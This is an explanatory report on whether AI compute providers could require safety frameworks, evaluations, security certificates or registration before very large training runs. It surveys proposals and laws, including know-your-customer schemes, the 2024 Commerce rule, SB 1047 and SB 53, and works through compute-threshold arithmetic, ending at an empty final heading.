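# Safety and security attestations compute providers could require before large AI training runs

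## Compute providers, training runs and the kinds of proof a provider could ask for

A compute provider is a company that supplies large amounts of AI computing power to others or to its own AI division. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out data centers full of specialized chips, and most of the companies that train the leading AI models (the developers) depend on them. Some researchers have therefore proposed that a provider should refuse to serve a very large training run until the developer provides evidence about safety and security. As of December 2026, this idea is under discussion but has not been put into practice.

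*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the usual reasons for placing a check at this point. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can acquire or run unnoticed. Chips are physical goods, so their owner can withhold them, which is much harder with data or algorithms. The owner can also measure their use. Few companies hold these chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The article also concedes that controlling compute becomes less effective as methods improve, because a given level of ability then takes less computing, and that it works poorly for small specialized models.

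Some developers own their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" rather than "cloud company" to include firms like Meta, which supply computing power mainly to themselves. If such firms were excluded, an AI company could escape a check by labeling its use as internal.

### What a large training run is

During training, software feeds a model large amounts of data, usually text, measures the error in the model's predictions and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce that error. A training run is this process from start to finish. Its size is usually given as the amount of computation it used, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. The largest run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026 was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.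 A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies.

No single chip can train a large AI model in a useful time. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A single A100 would have needed about 6,500 years.

The chips also need fast links because they depend on one another's results, and a chip waiting for data sits idle. In one common arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After each step, they pool their corrections so that all the copies stay identical before the next step begins. Other arrangements split the model itself across chips, which must then exchange intermediate results within every step. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji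 and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta runs more than 100,000 chips in step across several neighboring buildings, where a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Communication can also slow training at much smaller scales. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that communication between chips limited training on the Alps supercomputer more than the chips' own speed did. After extensive tuning, the system kept about 80% of the ideal speed-up at 4,096 chips.

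A very large run therefore needs many chips close together on one fast network, and few sites offer that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first. Amazon owns the site, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. By Epoch AI's figures, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

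Developers can use more chips to finish a training run sooner or fewer chips over a longer run, but both options have limits. Using more chips leaves fewer for other work. Transformer reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025. During a longer run, better hardware and methods become available, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It also finds that the training time of leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, a trend that would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Evidence that a provider accepts at the start of a run could therefore be most of a year old by the end.

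### How developers obtain the capacity

Developers seldom approach a provider with a request for one named run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips.

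Companies that rent compute commit to it years ahead. Citing Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, as of November 10, 2026. Some of the agreements may require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that individual deals run from one to 20 years. CoreWeave, a compute provider, gives a weighted average contract length of five years in its *2025 Annual Report*, up from four a year earlier.

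A developer decides what to run on the capacity it has reserved, and the final training runs that produce released models use a small part of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies and measure money, not FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. If the 2024 proportion still held, final runs took roughly a twentieth of all the compute OpenAI used in 2025.

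Anthropic also uses software to assign its jobs among different kinds of chips at several providers, as Forlini describes, so a provider may not know in advance which jobs will run on its machines. To attach a condition to one large run, the provider would need a clause in the long-term contract requiring the developer to give notice before using reserved chips for such a run. The obvious times to negotiate that clause are when the developer signs the contract, renews it or buys more capacity.

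Some purchases come at shorter notice. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A provider can consider each such sale afresh. Long contracts can also allow early exits. SpaceX's listing documents, quoted by Willison (2026), show Anthropic paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. The notice period is about as long as the GPT-4 run took, so if a provider relied on this clause alone and gave notice on the first day of a run, the run could still finish before the contract ended.

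Providers also have conflicts of interest. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at one of the sites it rents to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, compete with it, hold stakes in it and buy its products. Forlini notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that these suppliers could learn things about its business that help them compete. Requiring safety documents would give them more of this information. Refusing a customer would also be expensive for some providers. CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for as much as 85% of its contracted future revenue at the start of 2025, and still up to 35% at the end of the year.

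It may be unclear which company is the provider. Epoch AI's records list Microsoft as the user of Helios, a CoreWeave site, but Microsoft also provides compute to others. Anthropic has begun leasing data centers that outside partners will manage for it, and the chips, buildings and money for these can come from different companies. Epoch AI describes roughly $35 billion of debt for chip systems, with the chip company Broadcom conditionally supporting much of the financing if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders in such a deal count on years of uninterrupted payments, so they would have reason to resist a clause that lets somebody switch off the service.

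### Attestation, certification, verification and registration

People often use these words loosely when they discuss proof. Suppose a landlord rents a commercial kitchen to a caterer and wants to know that the food will be safe.

As a condition of the lease, the caterer signs a statement that its staff keep the refrigerators cold enough. This is an attestation, a signed statement by a named party that something is true. It is also a self-attestation, because the caterer is describing itself and nobody else has checked. Some writers call this self-certification, which is confusing because certification normally involves somebody else.

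In certification, a food-safety inspector visits the caterer, compares its practice with a written standard and issues a statement of the result. The landlord then needs to trust the caterer less, but has to trust the inspector and ask which refrigerators the inspector opened and when.

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the person making the claim does not control. A landlord can verify the temperature of a caterer's refrigerator by putting a thermometer in it. The caterer's own temperature log would not count, because it is one more statement from the same source. A compute provider's allocation logs, bills and usage records play a similar role to the thermometer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing these records to establish how much computing a customer has received.

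Finally, the caterer enters its name on the town's list of food businesses. This is registration, a filing with a public authority that identifies someone, whether or not the authority approves anything. From the entry, the landlord can learn whom the town would call after an outbreak of food poisoning, but may learn nothing about the refrigerators. A real example from financial regulation is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its sale of shares. The cover states that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has approved the shares or passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

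### The four kinds of evidence

A provider could ask a developer for four things:

- A published safety framework, which is a developer's document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, is evidence of what the developer has publicly committed itself to do.
- Evaluation results, which come from tests for dangerous abilities or unsafe behavior, are evidence of how a particular model performed on particular tests.
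- A security certificate is evidence that an outside auditor found the developer's protections against intrusion and theft to meet a stated standard, for the systems and the period that the auditor examined.
- Registration with a regulator is evidence that a public authority has a record of the developer or the model and knows whom to contact.

A compute provider could ask a developer for a written safety plan, test results for some of its models, an inspector's certificate for its security measures, and proof that it is on a government register. A developer asking to start a training run can offer test results only for earlier models, because the new one does not exist yet.

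A provider could confirm with the auditor that a certificate is genuine, or with the regulator that a registration exists. It is harder to verify the claims behind these documents. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot currently establish whether a developer ran a particular evaluation without direct access to the developer's code and data.

### Conditions in a contract and conditions in law

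A compute provider may require a safety or security attestation before a large training run as a precaution, or because the law forbids it from supplying compute to developers who lack one. The contract clause could have the same wording in both cases, but it would work differently.

A provider that sets a condition in its own contract can choose what evidence to require and change the list quickly. It can also waive the condition for a customer it does not want to lose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can divide its computing among several providers or several countries. This is harder for a single very large run because the chips have to communicate so much. But the developer could instead move the whole run to a competitor with enough linked chips, and one provider's contract cannot prevent that.

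A legal condition applies equally to competing providers, at least within one country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require large providers to check who their customers are, what they intend to build and whether they comply with safety rules, and to deny unverified customers any computing above a set level. Other industries already have similar duties. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which by law check passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and banks, which keep records and act against illicit flows of money. If a provider refused to serve a rival and the rival suspected commercial motives, the provider could also point to its legal duty. Such a duty matters most where the provider and the developer are the same company, because under a contractual condition the company would be asking itself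 for proof.

Mixed arrangements are possible. For example, a law might require only the developer to register, and a provider might then choose to ask for the registration receipt.

Anyone designing such a condition, whether a provider or a legislator, has to settle several questions, roughly in this order:

1. Who has proposed conditions of this kind, and what does the law already require?
2. Which training runs should need proof?
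3. How can a provider check that a developer has registered with a regulator?
4. What can a developer truthfully state about a model that does not exist yet?
5. What does a security certificate cover, and what does it leave out?
6. Does a developer's unverified statement about itself change its behavior?
7. When can a provider rely on an outside certifier?
8. What can the provider observe for itself while the run is under way?
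9. How often should it repeat the checks, and what should it do when one fails?

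## Proposals to make compute access conditional, and where the law stands

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires a compute provider to see evidence of safety before it serves a large training run. Researchers and one large provider have proposed such conditions since 2023. In 2024, the US Commerce Department and the California legislature each drafted requirements for providers. California's governor vetoed the state bill, and the federal rule was still a proposal when its status was last recorded. The frontier AI laws passed since then apply to developers but not to providers.

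### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, an early proposal published in May 2023, called for governments to license developers of the most capable models. These developers would notify a regulator before large training runs, assess the risks and test each model before release. The paper also proposed licensing the data centers where developers train and run these models. To get a license, an operator would have to show that it had adequate cybersecurity, physical security and safety engineering, and possibly that it complied with export controls.

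Microsoft's blueprint borrowed the phrase "know your customer" from banking, where rules of that name require banks to establish who their clients are. Developers would also have to "know the cloud" on which they built and ran their models, so they would be checking providers at least as much as providers checked them. Providers would prove things about their own buildings and networks and, in sensitive cases, identify their customers, but the blueprint did not list safety documents for them to collect before a training run. Microsoft also had an interest in licensing, since a company of its size could meet the requirements more easily than a small competitor could.

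Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, turned the banking idea into a scheme for the US government to run. They pointed out that American cloud companies had no duty to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips could still use them over the internet. Their scheme would work as follows:

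- The government sets a threshold, measured in total operations, and revises it as training methods improve. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations.
- A provider identifies every customer above the threshold, looks for signs of fraud and keeps records.
- The provider reports any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile written by the government.
- Where the government names an entity of concern, the provider denies it access.

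Under this scheme, the government decides which customers to refuse and the provider carries out the decision. Customers must prove their identity but need not prove anything about the safety of their models. Egan and Heim also see the provider as a natural place to check compliance if a later law were to apply to models above a compute threshold. They cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the United States allow its most advanced chips to be sold only to buyers who agree to minimum safety standards. A seller loses its leverage once the chips are delivered, whereas a provider that rents them out can withdraw access at any time.

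Heim and colleagues went further in 2024 and described four roles for providers:

- As securers, they protect their sites and networks so that intruders cannot steal a model or disrupt it.
- As record keepers, they retain basic information about who used how much computing, and hand it to the government when a law or warrant requires it.
- As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and whether its use of the chips matches what it has declared.
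- As enforcers, they restrict or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Of these proposals, the last two roles come closest to an attestation before training. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could ask a developer for proof that it had notified the government of a run above the threshold, and release the chips only after seeing it. A regulation could make this compulsory and extend it to any approval the law required. Providers could also write safety conditions into their terms of service without waiting for a law.

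A developer might reserve enough chips for a run above the threshold but say that it will train several smaller models. It would tell the provider how it planned to divide the computing, and the provider would compare the plan with actual use. If the two did not match, the provider could ask for an explanation, as a bank does about a strange transaction, or refer the case to the regulator. Responses could escalate from slowing the customer's access or stopping one job to closing the account. The paper recommends spot checks for less risky activity and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. It also separates verification from enforcement, because a provider may need to act on information from the police, and because a violation the provider finds itself may call for something other than cutting off the chips.

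Heim and colleagues call this a conceptual model, not a plan ready to implement. Under its main condition, the provider would only have to check a receipt, not judge whether a model was safe. But a government office would have to issue that receipt. When the paper appeared, Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required developers to report very large training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so a provider today could not get proof that a developer had reported a run under it.

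### The Commerce Department's 2024 rule

Executive Order 14110 also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report when foreign customers trained powerful models. Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021, had already called for identity checks on foreign customers to guard against hackers who rent American servers. In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, combined both requirements in one draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

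The draft applied to American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning raw computing power rented over the internet. Each company would have to run a written program for identifying its foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers. It would also have to certify its compliance every year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) says a provider would have 15 days to report to Commerce once it had "knowledge" of a transaction in which a foreign customer could train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Commerce would also gain the power to prohibit or restrict foreign access to American services, according to The National Law Review.

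Even if it had taken effect, this rule would have fallen short of setting a condition on training. Providers could have reported a transaction after it happened, so they would not have had to withhold compute while waiting for a response. Customers would not have had to show providers that their models would be safe. The rule also covered only foreign customers, so providers would not have had to report a run by OpenAI or Anthropic on rented American chips. Heim and colleagues argued for extending the records to domestic customers for this reason.

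Industry groups objected to the draft during the comment period, which ended in April 2024. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the draft's definition of covered services had no coherent scope and that it gave too little guidance on what an adequate identification program would contain. It wanted Commerce to develop industry-vetted programs against abuse before imposing the rule. BSA, a trade association of software companies, suggested requiring reports on AI training only when a foreign customer used a very large, defined amount of computing, such as 10^26 FLOP.

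The rule was last recorded as a proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. A presidential notice from the same month, published on the government's document site, govinfo, continues the national emergency over malicious cyber activity and records the revocation of Order 14110. It lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under that emergency and does not mark it as revoked. The order supporting the identity checks was therefore still in force at that date, but the one supporting the training reports was not. Commerce could in principle finalize the rule without its AI provisions.

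### Computing clusters in California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener and passed by the legislature in August 2024, came closer to addressing a domestic developer who rents chips for one large run. Most of the bill concerned developers, who would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training a model and assess its potential for severe harm before using or releasing it, among other requirements. A separate part set duties for operators of computing clusters, which the bill defined as machines joined by a data-center network of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.

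About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would provide that capacity in the number format common in training. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations if it ran continuously at its theoretical maximum speed. A model trained with more operations than that could fall under the bill if its training also cost more than $100 million.

The operator's duties applied whenever a customer used enough computing to train such a model. It had to:

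- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat both steps before each further use on that scale;
- keep logs of access, and keep records for seven years for the state attorney general;
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

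An operator would therefore have known before the run that the customer was probably going to train a covered model. The bill did not require the operator to ask whether the developer had written the safety protocol the bill also required, or to refuse service if it had not. Adding that requirement would have taken little new text but would have greatly changed the operator's role. The duties also applied only when there was a customer, so a company that trained on its own cluster could have argued that they did not apply.

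Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he criticized it for regulating models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and warned that it could create a false sense of security. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which kept duties for developers but dropped those for cluster operators.

### Export controls and remote customers

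US export controls are where a provider may already have to refuse a training customer. In a May 2025 policy statement, the Commerce Department warned that a company may need a license to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider abroad if it knows the provider will use them to train AI models for parties based in China or certain other countries, where the purpose is military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same can apply to Americans who support such training. Providers covered by these rules have to consider who the customer is and what the model is for, and a strong safety framework does not exempt the customer.

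Members of Congress have tried to give Commerce clearer authority over rented chips. Egan and Heim describe a House bill from July 2023 that would have banned Chinese customers from using controlled chips through the cloud. They opposed it because they thought a blanket ban would reduce American companies' market share and push China toward its own suppliers. They argued that a provider could instead limit or end a particular customer's access. A later bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce apply export controls to remote use of controlled hardware, but would not itself specify what providers must check. The House passed it in January 2026, but it still needed Senate approval after that.

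Other export measures from this period applied to hardware. The Framework for AI Diffusion, a January 2025 rule that limited chip exports to most of the world, never took full effect because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The US also withdrew a draft rule that would have required its approval for advanced chip exports worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

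### Who has duties under the frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers", meaning the companies that put a model on the market, which here are the developers.

Bills in Congress have followed the same pattern. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have private assessors judge developers' risk management. The law firm King & Spalding describes a federal bill that would cover models based on their capabilities rather than a fixed compute threshold. Government experts would revise the tests for which models qualify, and the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance on dangers found in testing. The firm calls this in effect a mandatory checkpoint without a formal license.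 The checkpoint would apply to the model's developer, with no role for the compute provider.

So these laws and bills do not make compute providers responsible for checking developers. Some providers, such as Google and Meta, also train large models themselves, and in that role they have the same duties as any other developer.

The most far-reaching recent proposals came from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, among other criteria, and to let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). In September, Amodei called for slower progress and for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators,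 a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of progress at the frontier (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

The November plan covers training as well as release. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a developer would have to assess each frontier model when training or internal use starts. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine models for biological, cyber and other severe risks, and the government could stop a training run inside the company. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. The new plan instead proposes capability thresholds, which would block models whose safety and security had not kept up. Parekh thinks these powers together come close to a license to train.

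The duties in Parekh's summary fall on AI companies, agencies and testers, not on compute providers. Amodei's support for export legislation does not change this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names the three bills as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and all three deal with chips or the equipment for making them. Anthropic's voluntary steps are also decisions about its own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, but no provider has to enforce the wait.

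A power to block training would still give providers a definite decision to act on. According to Heim and colleagues, one use of a provider's control over the chips is to help a regulator enforce its rulings, for instance after it has denied a license. If Congress created such a power, it could also require providers to withhold compute from a developer whose run the agency had stopped. Amodei's plan appears to rely on evaluators inside the company to notice a run that should not be happening.

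In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. They roughly estimate that capping the last category at 15% would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. Even under this plan, compute providers would not have to check or decide anything, though their records could help the auditor.

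### Arguments for and against using providers

Supporters see a weakness in laws that deal only with developers. Heim and colleagues observe that governments learn about frontier development largely from what the companies choose to report, and that the companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. A compute provider keeps its own records for billing and maintenance. One provider usually serves several AI companies, so a regulator can learn about many developers from a few sources. Banks already do comparable work, and there are far fewer providers capable of serving a frontier run than there are banks. Supporters add that a provider can suspend an account while a court or agency is still considering the case.

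Cloud companies already have to report images of child sexual abuse, and Heim and colleagues cite this as a precedent for giving them public duties. The precedent supports a duty to report or to ask for a document better than it supports a duty to judge safety. Such images are always illegal, but a large training run is lawful, and a provider cannot tell from usage data whether the run is careful or reckless.

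Opponents say that the work would be expensive and that providers often lack the information. Commerce believed that many companies already collected what its 2024 rule required, but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin thought this might be "a pious hope". i2Coalition complained that the rule's definition of a provider ignored how companies in the market get access to customer information. When a company rents chips to a second company, which rents them to a third, the first may know little about who is training what. Supporters would limit the scheme to large customers. Heim and colleagues would cover only those whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and BSA's suggested threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also restrict it to very large runs. The expense of paperwork is a weak objection for customers of that size. Resale would still be a problem, because a large run may pass through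 several companies, and a rule would have to specify which of them asks for the proof.

Confidentiality is harder to settle. Heim and colleagues accept that more reporting could lead to misuse or government overreach. They would have providers collect only basic information and keep most of it to themselves unless the law required its release. They add that European privacy law protects individuals much more strictly than companies. Their limits address customers' fears about the government but do little for a developer whose provider also sells a competing model, as Anthropic's does. The risk to that developer depends on what the provider asks for. A published safety framework and a regulator's receipt reveal almost nothing that a rival could use, while unpublished test results or a detailed security audit could reveal a great deal.

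Another concern is that private firms would act as regulators. Wilson Sonsini reads the Commerce draft as leaving providers to judge whether a customer was training a covered model. A cautious provider might refuse lawful customers, and one with a competing model might do so on purpose. Heim and colleagues propose that providers take actions defined in advance and refer difficult cases to the authorities. They expect little effect on competition because the measures would reach only the largest providers and customers. That reply is unconvincing, since those are the companies that compete with each other in AI. A rule that specifies which document the provider must accept is a better safeguard because it leaves less room for a commercial motive.

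Providers would also have to cooperate with one another. Heim and colleagues want common reporting standards so that a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its work among providers. Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on what providers may tell each other under antitrust law. Without that guidance, rivals that exchange information about their biggest customers would be taking a legal risk.

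Because developers can move abroad, Heim and colleagues say that the success of their scheme depends on several governments adopting it. They also worry that foreign customers, including governments, would trust American providers less if those providers reported to the US government. Egan and Heim think the United States could start alone, because it has most of the large cloud companies and strong influence over the supply of chips. They expect the US advantage to last longer if other countries adopt the same standards, so that a developer refused in one country would face the same standards in the next.

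## Deciding which training runs need proof

A compute provider that asks for evidence before very large training runs needs to recognize those runs in advance. The laws that regulate developers define them mainly by the amount of computation, measured in FLOP. Providers sell chips by the hour, so they first have to convert between chip-hours and FLOP.

### Estimating a run from chips and time

The estimate is a single multiplication:

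total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Chip makers publish peak speeds, but chips run well below them in real training runs because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. A reasonable working assumption is 40% of peak.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days and cost about $139 million, or $1.5 million a day, at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 in the number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, a chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

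The same assumptions give these figures for other sizes and durations:

| Size of run | Chips for 30 days | Chips for 90 days | Chips for 270 days | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 32,000 | 11,000 | $139 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 960,000 | 320,000 | 107,000 | $1.4 billion |

Training runs longer than about 270 days are not worthwhile, so a developer would need a cluster of at least about 11,000 such chips for a 10^26 FLOP run to make sense.

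The same run would need fewer chips if they were newer. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), so about 14,000 of them could finish the run in 90 days. The run costs more at current rental prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74, the 32,000-chip run costs about $2.1 million a day and $190 million in total. This is a small expense for a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 50 times as much.

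A provider may not know in advance what share of the peak a customer will achieve. At 30%, the 90-day run needs about 43,000 chips, and at 50% about 26,000. To be safe, the provider could assume 100%, at which 32,000 chips would perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An H100 also performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains in 8-bit could reach 10^26 FLOP in about half the time.

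The developer can check the provider's estimate by calculating compute from the model's size and training data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every word and trains on 17 trillion words needs about 10^26 FLOP. If the two figures differ by much more than uncertainty about efficiency could explain, the provider has a reason to ask why.

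### Where the laws draw the line

The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act use 10^26. The four also differ in what they count toward the total and in whether a developer's revenue matters.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | What counts | Financial test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | None |
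| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | The original run and later fine-tuning or other material changes | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | The same as California | The same as California |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | 10^26 | The original run and later substantial changes | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |

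The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. No known model had passed 10^26 FLOP when the article appeared, but training Grok 4 has since taken about five times that much. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. A provider that adopted the EU threshold would have to examine runs costing as little as $14 million, which many more companies can afford.

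Under the American laws, every developer above the compute threshold has some duties, and financial tests determine which developers have heavier ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot stay under the revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. It exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a further tier in the FRONTIER Act, for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

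Under these tests, a start-up with several billion dollars from investors but no revenue could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and avoid the heavier duties in both states. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would not cover it either, because a developer must also have $50 million in revenue. A provider has little reason to copy these tests, since it cannot easily see the revenue of a customer's affiliates, and a customer that can pay $139 million for one run can also afford to prepare some documents.

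Providers will find it harder to determine which compute counts toward the total. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training at one provider, then copies the model to another and uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good results. Under the New York definition, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is over the threshold, but neither provider has supplied enough to cross it alone. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data. Developers generate this data by running an existing model, which looks to the provider like serving users, so a provider that counted only training jobs would get too low a total.

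Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new covered model. A provider could apply that test to a single job if it knew that the original model was covered, without knowing the model's whole history.

A provider could also make the opposite mistake and add up all the compute a customer uses. In 2024, final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. A running total of all its research compute would have passed the threshold long before any one model did.

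### What computation misses, and why laws still use it

A model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training computation increases, but its practical abilities are less predictable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero in arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training.

Better methods also make a fixed threshold less reliable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improvements in language-model methods have had the same effect as doubling the computing budget about every nine months. That pace gives four doublings in three years, so a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

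Fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques applied after initial training can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Many of these techniques use so little computation that including it barely changes the total. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, but that computation does not count as training.

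Small specialized models are the clearest gap in compute thresholds. Researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, and it generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. For this kind of risk, President Biden's revoked executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A run at that threshold needs about 32 H100s for 90 days and costs around $139,000. A provider could not distinguish it by size from thousands of ordinary jobs and would have to know what data the customer was using.

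A training run below the computation threshold may still produce a dangerous model. But the provider has to decide whether to require proof before anyone can test the model, and the developer can estimate computation in advance. The provider can then compare the estimate with its own records afterward. A high threshold also leaves out nearly all universities and small companies, because large runs are expensive. The law-journal article concludes that a threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny, and that lawmakers should be able to update it.

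The threshold should rise as runs grow if the aim is to examine the most capable models of the day, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to examine any model able to cause severe harm. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. A provider sets its condition to get evidence about severe risk, which argues for a falling threshold, but each reduction brings in more customers and more paperwork.

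### When to ask for the evidence

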